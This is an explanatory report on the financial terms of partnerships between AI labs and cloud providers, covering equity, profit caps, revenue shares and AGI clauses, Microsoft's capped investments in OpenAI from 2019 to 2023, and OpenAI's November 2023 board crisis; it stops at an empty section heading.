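# Partnerships between AI labs and cloud providers: financial terms, incentives and control

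## What AI labs and cloud providers exchange

A partnership between an AI lab and a cloud provider is a set of contracts. The provider supplies computing power and usually money, and in return the lab gives some mix of shares, fees, purchase commitments and rights to its technology. An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. A cloud provider rents out computing power from its data centres. The three most important providers for these two labs are Microsoft, which runs Azure; Amazon, which runs Amazon Web Services (AWS); and Google, which runs Google Cloud.

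OpenAI has worked with Microsoft since 2019 and added Amazon as an investor in February 2026. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic in 2023, and Microsoft joined them in November 2025.

### Why the labs rent

Labs need compute, the processing capacity of large numbers of specialised chips, for both training and inference. Training a model means running huge quantities of text and other data through it until its internal numbers, called weights, settle into useful values. Inference means running the finished model to answer users. Training is harder to pay for because labs must pay before the model brings in any revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and that he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff study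 from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, cites his remark. One cloud provider told FTC staff that the quality of AI results was "mostly constrained by the amount of AI training computing resources".

Anthropic took in $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models. About four-fifths of this spending went on work that had not yet brought in revenue.

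Besides money, a data centre for AI needs land, permits, large amounts of electricity, cooling, and networks fast enough to let thousands of chips work on one calculation. The big cloud providers had been building such data centres for years and could fund more from their other businesses. Microsoft's capital spending reached $19 billion in one quarter of 2024, nearly all of it on cloud and AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also design AI chips. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that customers could use those chips only by renting them from the company that designed them.

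Labs do try to reduce this dependence. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes Anthropic Direct, a plan under which Anthropic began to arrange data centres in autumn 2026. Outside partners still find the land and power and run the buildings, and Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined total of at least $276 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

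### What the contracts contain

*Equity* is part ownership of the lab. In October 2025 Microsoft held roughly 27 percent of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake it valued at about $135 billion (Microsoft, *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, 2025). Shareholders gain if the lab becomes more valuable, but they are owed no fixed payment if it does not. They may also lack votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, provides for a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by "strategic business partners".

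Several terms limit or delay what an investor gets. An *ownership cap* limits the size of the investor's stake. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 percent. A *profit cap* limits the total profit an investor can collect, and any profit beyond that goes elsewhere. In January 2025, the reported cap on Microsoft's profits from OpenAI was $92 billion. *Milestone financing* releases the investment in parts. For example, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion at the start and $35 billion once OpenAI had met certain conditions.

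A *revenue share* is a fixed percentage of one partner's sales that it pays to the other. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20 percent, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news article from April 2026. Because the payment is based on sales, a lab owes it even when it is losing money. At 20 percent, a lab that sold $10 billion of services and spent $15 billion providing and developing them would owe its partner $2 billion on top of a $5 billion loss. Under the terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2026), OpenAI's payments run through 2030 but stop earlier if they reach a total that neither company has disclosed. This ceiling limits payments based on sales, so it differs from a profit cap.

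A *spending commitment* is the lab's promise to buy a minimum amount of cloud services, often payable even if the lab doesn't use the capacity. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Azure (Anthropic, 2025). Sean notes that in Anthropic's current contracts, the lab pays as the provider delivers the capacity, not at signing. The provider therefore bears the risk of building late, and the lab that of having too few customers when the machines arrive.

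When a cloud provider invests in an AI lab, some of the money can return to the provider through what FTC staff call *circular spending*. The provider buys shares in the lab for cash, and the lab spends much of that cash on the provider's cloud. The provider books those purchases as revenue and still owns the shares, so its real outlay is closer to the cost of running the machines than to the amount it invested. The lab has received computing power and paid for it in equity. Computing power is what the lab would mostly have bought anyway, but a "$10 billion investment" may include far less than $10 billion that the lab can spend as it likes.

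*Exclusivity* bars a lab from using other providers or from selling through them. For several years OpenAI had to buy all its cloud computing from Microsoft. Its API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models, was available only on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. A milder version, parity, lets the lab sell anywhere as long as the partner's customers get the same thing. In at least one partnership that the FTC staff examined, the lab could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud.

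A *right of first refusal* gives the provider the first chance to supply new capacity. The lab may go to another supplier only if the provider declines the order. Microsoft held this right over OpenAI's new capacity from January 2025, when it replaced exclusivity, according to GeekWire. The right leaves the lab freer than exclusivity does, but it can still deter other suppliers, who may prepare an offer and then see the provider take the order.

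An *IP (intellectual property) licence* lets the provider use the lab's technology. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models inside Copilot, its own assistant (Microsoft, 2025, *Microsoft and OpenAI evolve partnership to drive the next phase of AI*). A licence's value depends on what it covers. The right to run a finished model is useful until a better model comes along, whereas a right to the lab's research methods could help the provider build that better model itself. For this reason, Microsoft and OpenAI's October 2025 contract treated the two rights separately and let the research rights lapse sooner. The value also depends on whether the licence is exclusive, since a lab that grants a non-exclusive licence may license the same technology to the provider's competitors.

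In *resale*, a cloud provider sells access to a lab's models through its marketplace, a catalogue of AI models from many companies that customers can build into their own software. Amazon's is Bedrock, Google's is Vertex AI, and Microsoft runs one on Azure. The food-delivery company DoorDash uses Bedrock to access the models behind its voice assistant. The customer pays the cloud provider, which keeps a part and passes the rest to the lab. Many businesses already have a contract and a security review with one of the three clouds, so the marketplace spares the lab a long sales process. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026).

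Resale also affects how to interpret a lab's reported revenue. Anthropic counts the full amount that customers pay through the clouds as revenue and records the provider's share as a selling expense, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. In a hypothetical sale where the customer pays $100 and the cloud provider keeps $20, Anthropic would report $100 in revenue, while a lab that counted only what it received would report $80.

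### One company in four roles

These terms can make one cloud provider the investor, supplier, distributor and rival of the same lab. Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic and rents it chips. It sells Claude to businesses through Vertex AI, and it also sells its own Gemini models to many of the same businesses. The FTC staff described a "triple position as an investor, intermediary, and market participant", and supplier is a fourth role. According to Forlini, Anthropic's prospectus calls the relationships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex" and adds that all three are also customers of Anthropic.

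These roles give a cloud provider conflicting incentives. Suppose a bank that had planned to use Gemini chooses Claude on Vertex AI instead. Google loses the sale of its own model, but it keeps part of what the bank pays, may collect rent on the chips that run Claude, and owns a stake in Anthropic, which has become slightly more valuable. An ordinary competitor would get none of this, so it would have more reason than Google to want Anthropic to do badly.

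The conflict is sharper when chips are scarce, because Google's Gemini teams cannot use the chips it rents to Anthropic. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs", and that they may learn about its business from the computing it orders and use that knowledge to compete with it. These warnings are risk factors, the part of a prospectus where companies list what might go wrong. They show that Anthropic's lawyers thought the possibility worth disclosing to investors, but they are not evidence that any provider has behaved this way.

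### Which terms pay in which outcome

A contract's value to each side depends on how the lab fares. Four outcomes are enough to show the differences. The lab may fail, meaning it can no longer pay its bills. It may earn moderate profits, or very large ones. Or it may build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though each contract has its own definition. AGI is a separate case because a contract can attach consequences to building it, regardless of how much the lab is earning.

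| What the provider holds | Lab fails | Moderate profits | Very large profits | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity | Little or nothing | Small gain or loss, depending on the price paid | Grows with the lab's value | Grows with the lab's value |
| Equity under a profit cap | Little or nothing | Same as other equity | Stops paying at the cap | Stops paying at the cap |
| Revenue share | Pays until sales stop | Percentage of sales | Larger sum, up to any total cap | Continues, unless an AGI clause ends it |
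| Spending commitment | Pays until the lab defaults | Pays in full | Pays in full | Pays in full |
| IP licence | Existing models, if the licence survives | Saves the cost of building similar models | A leading model for the provider's own products | Most valuable of all, unless an AGI clause ends it |
| Resale | Ends as customers leave | Portion of marketplace sales | Larger portion in dollars | Depends on whether the lab still sells this way |

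In a hypothetical deal, a provider pays $10 billion for a 20 percent stake in a lab. The lab commits to buying $10 billion of computing from the provider over five years, at $2 billion a year, which costs the provider $6 billion in total to supply. The lab also gives the provider 20 percent of its revenue.

If the lab collapses after two years, having sold $5 billion of services in total, the provider will have collected $1 billion in revenue share and made $1.6 billion on the computing. Its shares in the lab will be worthless, leaving it with a net loss of $7.4 billion. It will also need a new customer for the machines, though this may be the smaller problem while chips are in demand. One provider in the FTC study expected to resell such capacity or use it itself.

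Suppose the lab does moderately well, with $40 billion in sales over the five years and a final value of $50 billion. The provider's shares are worth $10 billion, the same as it paid for them. Its whole gain of $12 billion comes from the other two terms, $8 billion from the revenue share and $4 billion from the computing. A provider with such a contract can therefore make a good profit even if the lab disappoints all its other shareholders.

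The order reverses when profits are very large. If the lab sells $200 billion over the same period and is worth $1 trillion at the end, the computing still brings in $4 billion and the revenue share $40 billion, but the stake is worth $200 billion. This is the only one of the three cases in which a profit cap would matter. A cap at ten times the original investment would limit the provider to $100 billion from its stake, and the rest would go to whomever the contract named.

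These terms carry different risks for the lab. Equity requires no cash payments in a bad year. A revenue share shrinks when sales fall, but the lab must pay it even if it is losing money. The spending commitment is the riskiest, because the lab owes the same amount even if customers leave, so a poor year can lead to default.

The last outcome depends on whether the contract has an *AGI clause*, a term that changes the partner's rights once someone declares that AGI exists. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI had one until April 2026. Under the version Microsoft published in October 2025, the revenue share would end once an expert panel confirmed OpenAI's declaration. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. In the invented case, if a panel confirmed the declaration after three years, the provider would lose two years of revenue share, probably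 the two best, but keep its shares. Because billions of dollars depend on how AGI is defined, such a clause gives the lab a reason to declare AGI early and its partner a reason to dispute the declaration.

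## Microsoft's investments in OpenAI and the limit on its profits, 2019 to early 2023

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab whose donors included Elon Musk. A nonprofit has no owners, so it cannot raise money by selling shares. In 2017 the founders fell out over who should control the lab and how it should pay for larger models, according to Fortune (2025). Musk left, Sam Altman became chief executive, and Microsoft became the main backer. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, up to $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023, on terms that limited the total it could collect.

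Much of the evidence about motives comes from Musk's later lawsuit against both companies. A jury found in May 2026 that he had filed it too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), but by then many internal emails, memos and depositions were public. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of these documents, calls them a "partial record" because Musk's side selected them to support his claims. They are still better evidence of what executives wanted in 2019 than the same executives' testimony seven years later.

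### Why OpenAI created a capped-profit company

At first, cloud providers gave OpenAI discounts on computing in the hope of publicity. Under an early deal with Amazon, the lab got $50 million of computing for $10 million. In 2016 it moved to Microsoft, on terms that Altman described to Musk as a $50 million donation of computing over three years. The following year OpenAI wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, thought the attention would help Azure but wrote, "I won't take a complete bath to do it." OpenAI took the project to Google.

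A company could justify donating tens of millions of dollars for the publicity, but not billions. Microsoft and other large backers wanted a financial return, according to Fortune, but a charity cannot pay its donors a share of its profits.

In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which investors would share in the profits while the nonprofit's board ran the business. OpenAI called it a "capped-profit" company because each investor agreed in advance to a maximum return, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The first investors, who included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures, could receive up to 100 times what they invested. TechCrunch calculated at the time that someone who invested $10 million could collect $1 billion before the cap took effect.

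Employees also received capped stakes. OpenAI was competing for researchers with companies such as Google DeepMind. It said the new structure would let it "attract employees with startup-like equity", in a passage that Vice quoted.

Several rules were meant to keep investors from steering the lab. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. According to *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* (Irpan, 2020), investors and employees also signed agreements that put OpenAI's principles ahead of profit.

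### What the first $1 billion bought

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI, announced on 22 July 2019, came with a profit cap of $20 billion, according to Ithildin's *Musk v Altman*, an anonymous digest of the court record. Microsoft was not part of the round with the 100-times cap, and Fortune (2019) reported that OpenAI had said later investors would get different caps.

In return for its investment, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). Much of the investment took the form of Azure computing (Fortune, 2023), so the deal was an early case of circular spending.

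The two companies also agreed to build new supercomputers in Azure. Microsoft (2019) presented them as a platform for OpenAI's work towards AGI. The first was running within six months, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT.

Microsoft also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI. OpenAI had considered building products itself, but it wrote in the 2019 announcement that this "would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Licensing looked like a way for OpenAI to earn money while staying a research lab. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune that the lab had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse any licence that went against its mission.

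Microsoft's executives were mainly worried about Google. In June 2019 Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, emailed Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates, the co-founder. Scott wrote that he had become "very, very worried" when he saw how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Gates would have preferred Microsoft to build its own models. That month Scott and Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, asked Microsoft's board to approve the investment. In a memo that GeekWire describes, they warned that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and lacked the experience to catch up quickly alone. Scott also wanted a "frontier AI workload", meaning a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of data centres AI needed.

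Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, did not expect the cap on profits to cost the company much. In an email of 14 July 2019, eight days before the deal was announced, she wrote that the cap was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Azure revenue to far exceed the capped return if OpenAI succeeded.

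Microsoft's investment also gave it a veto over some of OpenAI's decisions. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019 describes approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure, mergers and payments to partners. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85 percent. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and could not direct OpenAI's research, but it could block a reorganisation. Michael Wetter, who works on Microsoft's corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had never refused a request for approval.

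### The original AGI clause

OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles published in 2018, defines AGI by comparison with human work. VentureBeat quoted the version in OpenAI's description of its structure: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The definition does not specify which jobs count, whether physical work is included, or whether a system must do the work or only be capable of it.

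The nonprofit's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. According to an earlier version of OpenAI's page *Our structure*, any system it judged to be AGI would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which covered only pre-AGI technology. OpenAI has since rewritten the page to describe the reorganisation of October 2025.

Under this wording, a declaration would have left Microsoft with no right to the new model, but Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had.

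It is less clear what would have happened to Microsoft's share of the profits. "Other commercial terms" could include it, but journalists covering the deal assumed that Microsoft would still collect its profits up to the cap, even if they came from AGI. Sources also conflict on whether the licence covered AGI. Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, told the court that the 2023 agreement gave Microsoft access to AGI too (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*), but OpenAI was still publicly describing AGI as excluded after that agreement. A lawyer's summary during cross-examination is weak evidence against the company's own description. However, that description was also a summary, and the agreement may have treated access for research differently from the right to sell.

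Few people at Microsoft worried in 2019 about the clause giving up the company's rights to AGI, according to Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had written in 2018 that he saw no immediate breakthrough towards AGI at OpenAI. The rights had almost no value to executives who thought AGI was decades away, but became valuable once they thought it might arrive while the contract was in force.

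### The investments of 2021 and 2023

In February 2021, while the companies were negotiating a second investment, Altman told Microsoft's team that OpenAI was willing to change the proposed terms substantially. He wrote that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". The companies closed the deal for up to $2 billion in March and did not disclose it until January 2023.

The third investment was much larger, and Nadella had doubts about depending so heavily on OpenAI. In April 2022 he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft in the 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business. GeekWire reported that Nadella testified Microsoft was "outsourcing" the development of its core technology and could not afford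 a second supercomputer for its own teams, so he wanted rights to what OpenAI invented and a way for Microsoft's staff to learn from it. The 2023 agreement gave Microsoft exclusive rights to commercialise OpenAI's technology and let it place 20 engineers inside the lab during the first three years.

Microsoft announced the $10 billion investment on 23 January 2023, less than two months after the release of ChatGPT. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) stressed that it "remains a capped-profit company" under the nonprofit's governance. Microsoft could easily afford the investment, since paying it all at once and in cash, which it probably did not do, would have taken about 15 percent of the cash left over from a year of its operations after capital spending.

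Each investment had its own ceiling, which the contracts called a target redemption amount. The figures in Ithildin's digest are:

| Investment | Amount | Most Microsoft could collect | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion | 6 |
| Total | $13 billion | $92 billion | about 7 |

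The falling multiples fit OpenAI's 2019 statement that later investors would get lower caps because they took less risk. They also fit Altman's 2021 remark that the cap was in "single digits now", quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports the same total from Microsoft planning documents of early 2023.

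### Who would be paid first

Documents that Fortune (2023) saw shortly before the deal closed showed the order in which investors would be paid. First, a group called "first close partners", probably some of the earliest investors, would get back the money they had put in. Microsoft would then receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its $13 billion. According to *Who's getting the better deal in Microsoft's $10 billion tie-up* (Kahn, 2023), its share would then fall to 49 percent until it had collected its maximum, when its stake would pass to the nonprofit. An earlier account of the same terms, which Fortune (2023) relayed from the news site Semafor, adds that at the 49 percent stage other investors would take another 49 percent and the nonprofit 2 percent.

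OpenAI has confirmed in its statements that there was a cap and that anything above it belonged to the nonprofit, but the percentages come only from the leaked documents and people familiar with the deal.

If we leave out the earlier investors and assume that the $92 billion includes the $13 billion Microsoft had put in, Microsoft recovers its $13 billion at 75 cents on the dollar once OpenAI has made about $17.3 billion in profit (13 ÷ 0.75). It can then collect another $79 billion at 49 cents on the dollar, which takes about $161 billion of further profit (79 ÷ 0.49). Microsoft therefore reaches its cap when OpenAI's lifetime profit is about $179 billion.

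| OpenAI's total profit so far | Microsoft has received | Microsoft's share of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $7.5 billion | 75 cents |
| $17.3 billion | $13 billion | 49 cents |
| $50 billion | $29 billion | 49 cents |
| $100 billion | $53.5 billion | 49 cents |
| $179 billion | $92 billion | nothing |
| $500 billion | $92 billion | nothing |

Kahn instead counted the $92 billion as profit on top of the original $13 billion, for a total of $105 billion, which would require OpenAI to earn about $205 billion. The court record better supports a total of $92 billion, because the three ceilings add up to exactly that amount and a redemption amount would normally be the full sum that retires an investor's stake, including the capital.

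The cap would rise by 20 percent a year starting in 2025, according to a footnote in a memo to Microsoft's board, and this made a much bigger difference. Luciano-Adams describes the increase as applying to the whole $92 billion, while in Ithildin's digest it appears only beside the $60 billion from 2023. After four increases, the cap would be about $191 billion on the first reading and $156 billion on the second. OpenAI would need to earn roughly $380 billion or $310 billion, respectively, instead of $179 billion, before Microsoft's share ended.

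Kahn imagined that OpenAI would earn $350 million in 2024 and double its profit every year, a forecast he called hugely optimistic. Under a fixed cap, Microsoft would then have received its $92 billion by about the end of 2032. If the whole cap rose 20 percent every January from 2025, it would be close to $400 billion by that time, and Microsoft would keep collecting until 2035, when it would have received about $680 billion. The cap could grow this large because the increases compound during the many years a young company may take to make a profit.

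### The contract in the four outcomes

If OpenAI had failed, Microsoft's right to its profits would have been worth nothing. Failure was a real possibility in January 2023, when OpenAI expected to have lost more than $508 million in 2022 on costs of about $545 million. Microsoft could have lost less than $13 billion, since much of that sum was computing. It could also have lost more, since it was building data centres for OpenAI and diverting scarce chips from its own researchers. When Molo asked him about the $92 billion in court, Nadella replied that the figure could as well have been "zero" or "negative". Microsoft would still have had the supercomputers, what it had learned from building them, and perhaps the licence to existing models.

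Microsoft stood to do well even if OpenAI was only moderately successful. If OpenAI had earned $30 billion in total profit, Microsoft would have received about $19.2 billion, or 64 percent, leaving $10.8 billion for everyone else. Microsoft would also have been paid for computing, which OpenAI had to buy before there was any profit to divide. Piedmont Exedra reported that Nadella named Azure payments, the profit share and the return on equity as three separate sources of income. Microsoft could also use the models in its own products. Kahn estimated that if ChatGPT helped Microsoft's search engine, Bing, grow from 3 percent of the market to 10 percent, the extra revenue would probably cover the $10 billion investment.

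Once Microsoft reached its $92 billion cap, its percentage of OpenAI's total profit would have fallen as that profit grew. At $500 billion of total profit, Microsoft's share would have been about 18 percent. The cap applied only to the profit share, so Microsoft would still have sold Azure computing to OpenAI and sold products built on OpenAI's models.

The cap could have given Microsoft a reason to favor higher spending by OpenAI on Azure once Microsoft had received its maximum share of profits. If Azure kept 40 cents of each dollar of sales after costs, an extra dollar of OpenAI's spending would earn Microsoft 40 cents. Before Microsoft reached the cap, that dollar would also reduce OpenAI's profit by a dollar, so Microsoft would lose 49 cents of its profit share, or at least receive it later. After Microsoft reached the cap, it would gain the 40 cents without losing any profit share. It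 would then do best if OpenAI grew as large as possible and spent its income on computing, even though the nonprofit, next in line for the profits, would get less.

Microsoft stood to give up the most if OpenAI developed AGI. Kahn thought the deal would turn out badly for Microsoft only in that case, or if a rival developed AGI first. OpenAI might quickly earn enough to pay off the whole $105 billion, and Microsoft would then have a good profit on its $13 billion but no stake in what could be the most valuable technology ever made. Under the AGI clause, it would also have no licence to that technology. Microsoft might have continued to supply the computing, but OpenAI's public description of the contract included no guarantee of this.

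### Whether the cap served the mission

OpenAI argued that the structure let it take investors' money without giving them a claim on everything AGI might produce. If the lab succeeded, investors would get enough to make the risk worthwhile, but most of the value would go to a nonprofit whose purpose was to benefit everyone. Nadella said in court that Microsoft had backed a small lab "when no one else was willing". No donor was offering comparable sums, so the realistic alternatives to a capped investment were an ordinary investment or a much smaller lab.

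A cap can also make an investor more cautious. Suppose OpenAI had to choose between a safe plan that would earn $200 billion over its lifetime and a dangerous one with an even chance of earning $1 trillion or nothing. An ordinary shareholder with 49 percent would expect $98 billion from the safe plan and $245 billion from the dangerous one. Microsoft, capped at $92 billion, would get $92 billion from the safe plan and an average of only $46 billion from the dangerous one, so it would have good reason to oppose the gamble.

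The effect disappears when the sums are smaller. If the safe plan earned $20 billion and the risky one had an even chance of earning $100 billion or nothing, Microsoft would receive about $14 billion from the first and expect about $27 billion from the second, so like any other shareholder it would do better on average by gambling. The cap could restrain Microsoft only in decisions that might take OpenAI's profits near or beyond $179 billion. In 2023 the lab expected $1 billion of revenue for the following year. By comparison, Apple, one of the most profitable companies in the world, was making about $100 billion a year in profit.

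The nonprofit would own the surplus only after OpenAI had paid everyone with a capped stake their full target, which was an even higher threshold. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified as an expert for Musk, added up these targets and got $275 billion. Employees alone had a target of $150 billion, according to Ithildin. The nonprofit's own target was $6.08 billion, for the intellectual property it had contributed. This was 100 times the $60.8 million at which OpenAI had valued that property, a far higher multiple than Microsoft's, but only 2.2 percent of the total. The annual increases after 2025 would have raised the total further.

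Schizer asked whether Microsoft's contribution was worth 15 times the nonprofit's. Microsoft could answer that it had supplied nearly all the capital, while the nonprofit had contributed early research that nobody could turn into products without computing power. The nonprofit's valuation of $60.8 million is harder to defend, because the company was built on that research and investors valued the company at about $29 billion by January 2023.

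OpenAI needed more investment from Microsoft long before any cap on Microsoft's profits could apply. Mira Murati, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote in her notes that the goal people at the company cited most in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott needed to see this figure to justify investing as much as $10 billion more. OpenAI hired more salespeople and expanded its business with large companies, although in 2019 it had described licensing its technology to Microsoft as a way to avoid being distracted by products.

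Former employees told Kahn that even the 2019 investment had pushed the lab towards commercial products and towards language models at the expense of other research. Language models turned out to be a very good choice, and OpenAI might have made it anyway. Its leaders also had their own reasons to want revenue. But Murati's notes, which she wrote at the time and which match her later testimony under oath, describe an investor's expectations changing what the lab worked on. No limit on eventual profits could have prevented this, because the pressure came from OpenAI's need for cash.

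Under the AGI clause, OpenAI stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft if it was declared late. The commentator Siegler called the board's power to decide "a huge conflict of interest". Directors with stakes could not vote on such conflicts, which offered some protection, but directors without stakes still had reason to want the nonprofit's company free of its obligations.

Microsoft could not vote on a declaration, and no published exhibit shows that it asked the board to withhold one in these years. It could still influence the decision indirectly, because OpenAI could train models only on Microsoft's machines and needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise. A director considering a declaration would have had to think about how OpenAI would pay for computing afterwards.

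A test based on money would leave less room for argument, and the companies agreed on one that tied AGI to profits, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence*. Such a test would protect Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI made only to escape the licence. It would also change the clause's purpose, because a system that outperformed people at most work but had not yet earned much would remain under Microsoft's licence. The people who wrote the charter would most have wanted the board to be free to act in that situation.

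The cap was also a contract term that the parties could change. It was supposed to benefit everyone outside OpenAI and its investors, but those people had no say except through the nonprofit's board. That board oversaw a company that kept needing more capital, and investors can ask for a higher cap in exchange. The 20 percent annual increase may have entered the deal this way, though the exhibits do not record who proposed it. However, state attorneys general, who supervise charities in the United States, could object to a change that harmed the nonprofit.

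In February 2022, before the largest investment, Altman shared plans with Microsoft for a different structure at OpenAI, which included removing the nonprofit from formal control, according to Ithildin's summary of a court order. He cited the legal risk that a charity might be found to serve private interests, and said that the arrangement had become awkward as OpenAI grew more commercial. In October 2025 Microsoft exchanged its capped rights for ordinary shares, which have no upper limit on returns.

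## Control without votes: OpenAI's board crisis and Anthropic's safeguards, from 2023

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled the lab. The board could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, without asking any investor, and it did so on 17 November. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him had agreed to leave.

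### Five days in November

The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman, who was chairman, Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned that evening.

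Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors pressed the board to take Altman back, and he went to the office to negotiate. The talks failed, and late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new research team. He also wrote in the same post, which appears in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), that Microsoft remained committed to OpenAI and looked forward to working with Shear.

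On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and stepped down. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone. Analytics India Magazine put the number at 715 of 770 employees, or 93 percent, though it mistakenly reported that they had already left. Sutskever, who was still on the board, also signed. The next day Kevin Scott of Microsoft publicly promised to match their pay.

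Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached a deal. Altman returned as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who stayed on. Altman did not get his board seat back until March 2024, and he had to accept an outside investigation into the events. The new board included nobody from Microsoft, which would probably have asked for more if it had been dictating terms.

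### Microsoft's leverage

On the Monday, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher in *Satya Nadella on Hiring Sam Altman* (On with Kara Swisher, 2023) that Microsoft already had all the staff, computing power and data it needed. He said the $13 billion had bought Microsoft "significant rights", and that it could continue the two companies' joint work alone. He described Microsoft's position as "below them, above them, around them", because its engineers built the infrastructure and tools on which OpenAI's models ran.

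Nadella had good reason to exaggerate, because customers who had built software on OpenAI's models wanted to know whether those models would still work the following week. His claim about compute was true, and Microsoft also had its licence to the existing models. His claim about people was weaker, because the researchers who knew how to build the next model still worked for OpenAI. According to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella sees OpenAI as the Google, Microsoft or Meta*, the crisis led Microsoft to rethink its investment strategy and bring in the team of Inflection, a smaller AI lab, which suggests that Microsoft's executives knew they still lacked some of the people they needed.

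Microsoft openly used its job offers as leverage. Employees who resign in protest usually risk their income and their projects, and unemployed researchers could not rent the thousands of chips that research on large models needs. Microsoft offered both salaries and chips. Other companies were recruiting too, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. But only Microsoft had both the machines on which OpenAI's models ran and a licence to use the models.

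Compute could have given Microsoft a second source of leverage. Semafor reported during the crisis that OpenAI had so far received only a fraction of January's $10 billion investment, much of it as computing credits. Microsoft could therefore have hurt the lab by delaying what it still owed, though there is no public sign that it threatened to. Compute may still have influenced the directors, who would have known without being told that OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

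Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models made closing the company a less effective option for the board. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was a coherent position for a charity whose duty was to humanity rather than shareholders. If the directors believed that OpenAI had become dangerous, closing it might be better than running it badly. But Microsoft could already use the models and had offered to hire the staff, so closing OpenAI would no longer stop the work. The same people would continue it inside an ordinary company, with no nonprofit board above them.

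### Loyalty and the share sale

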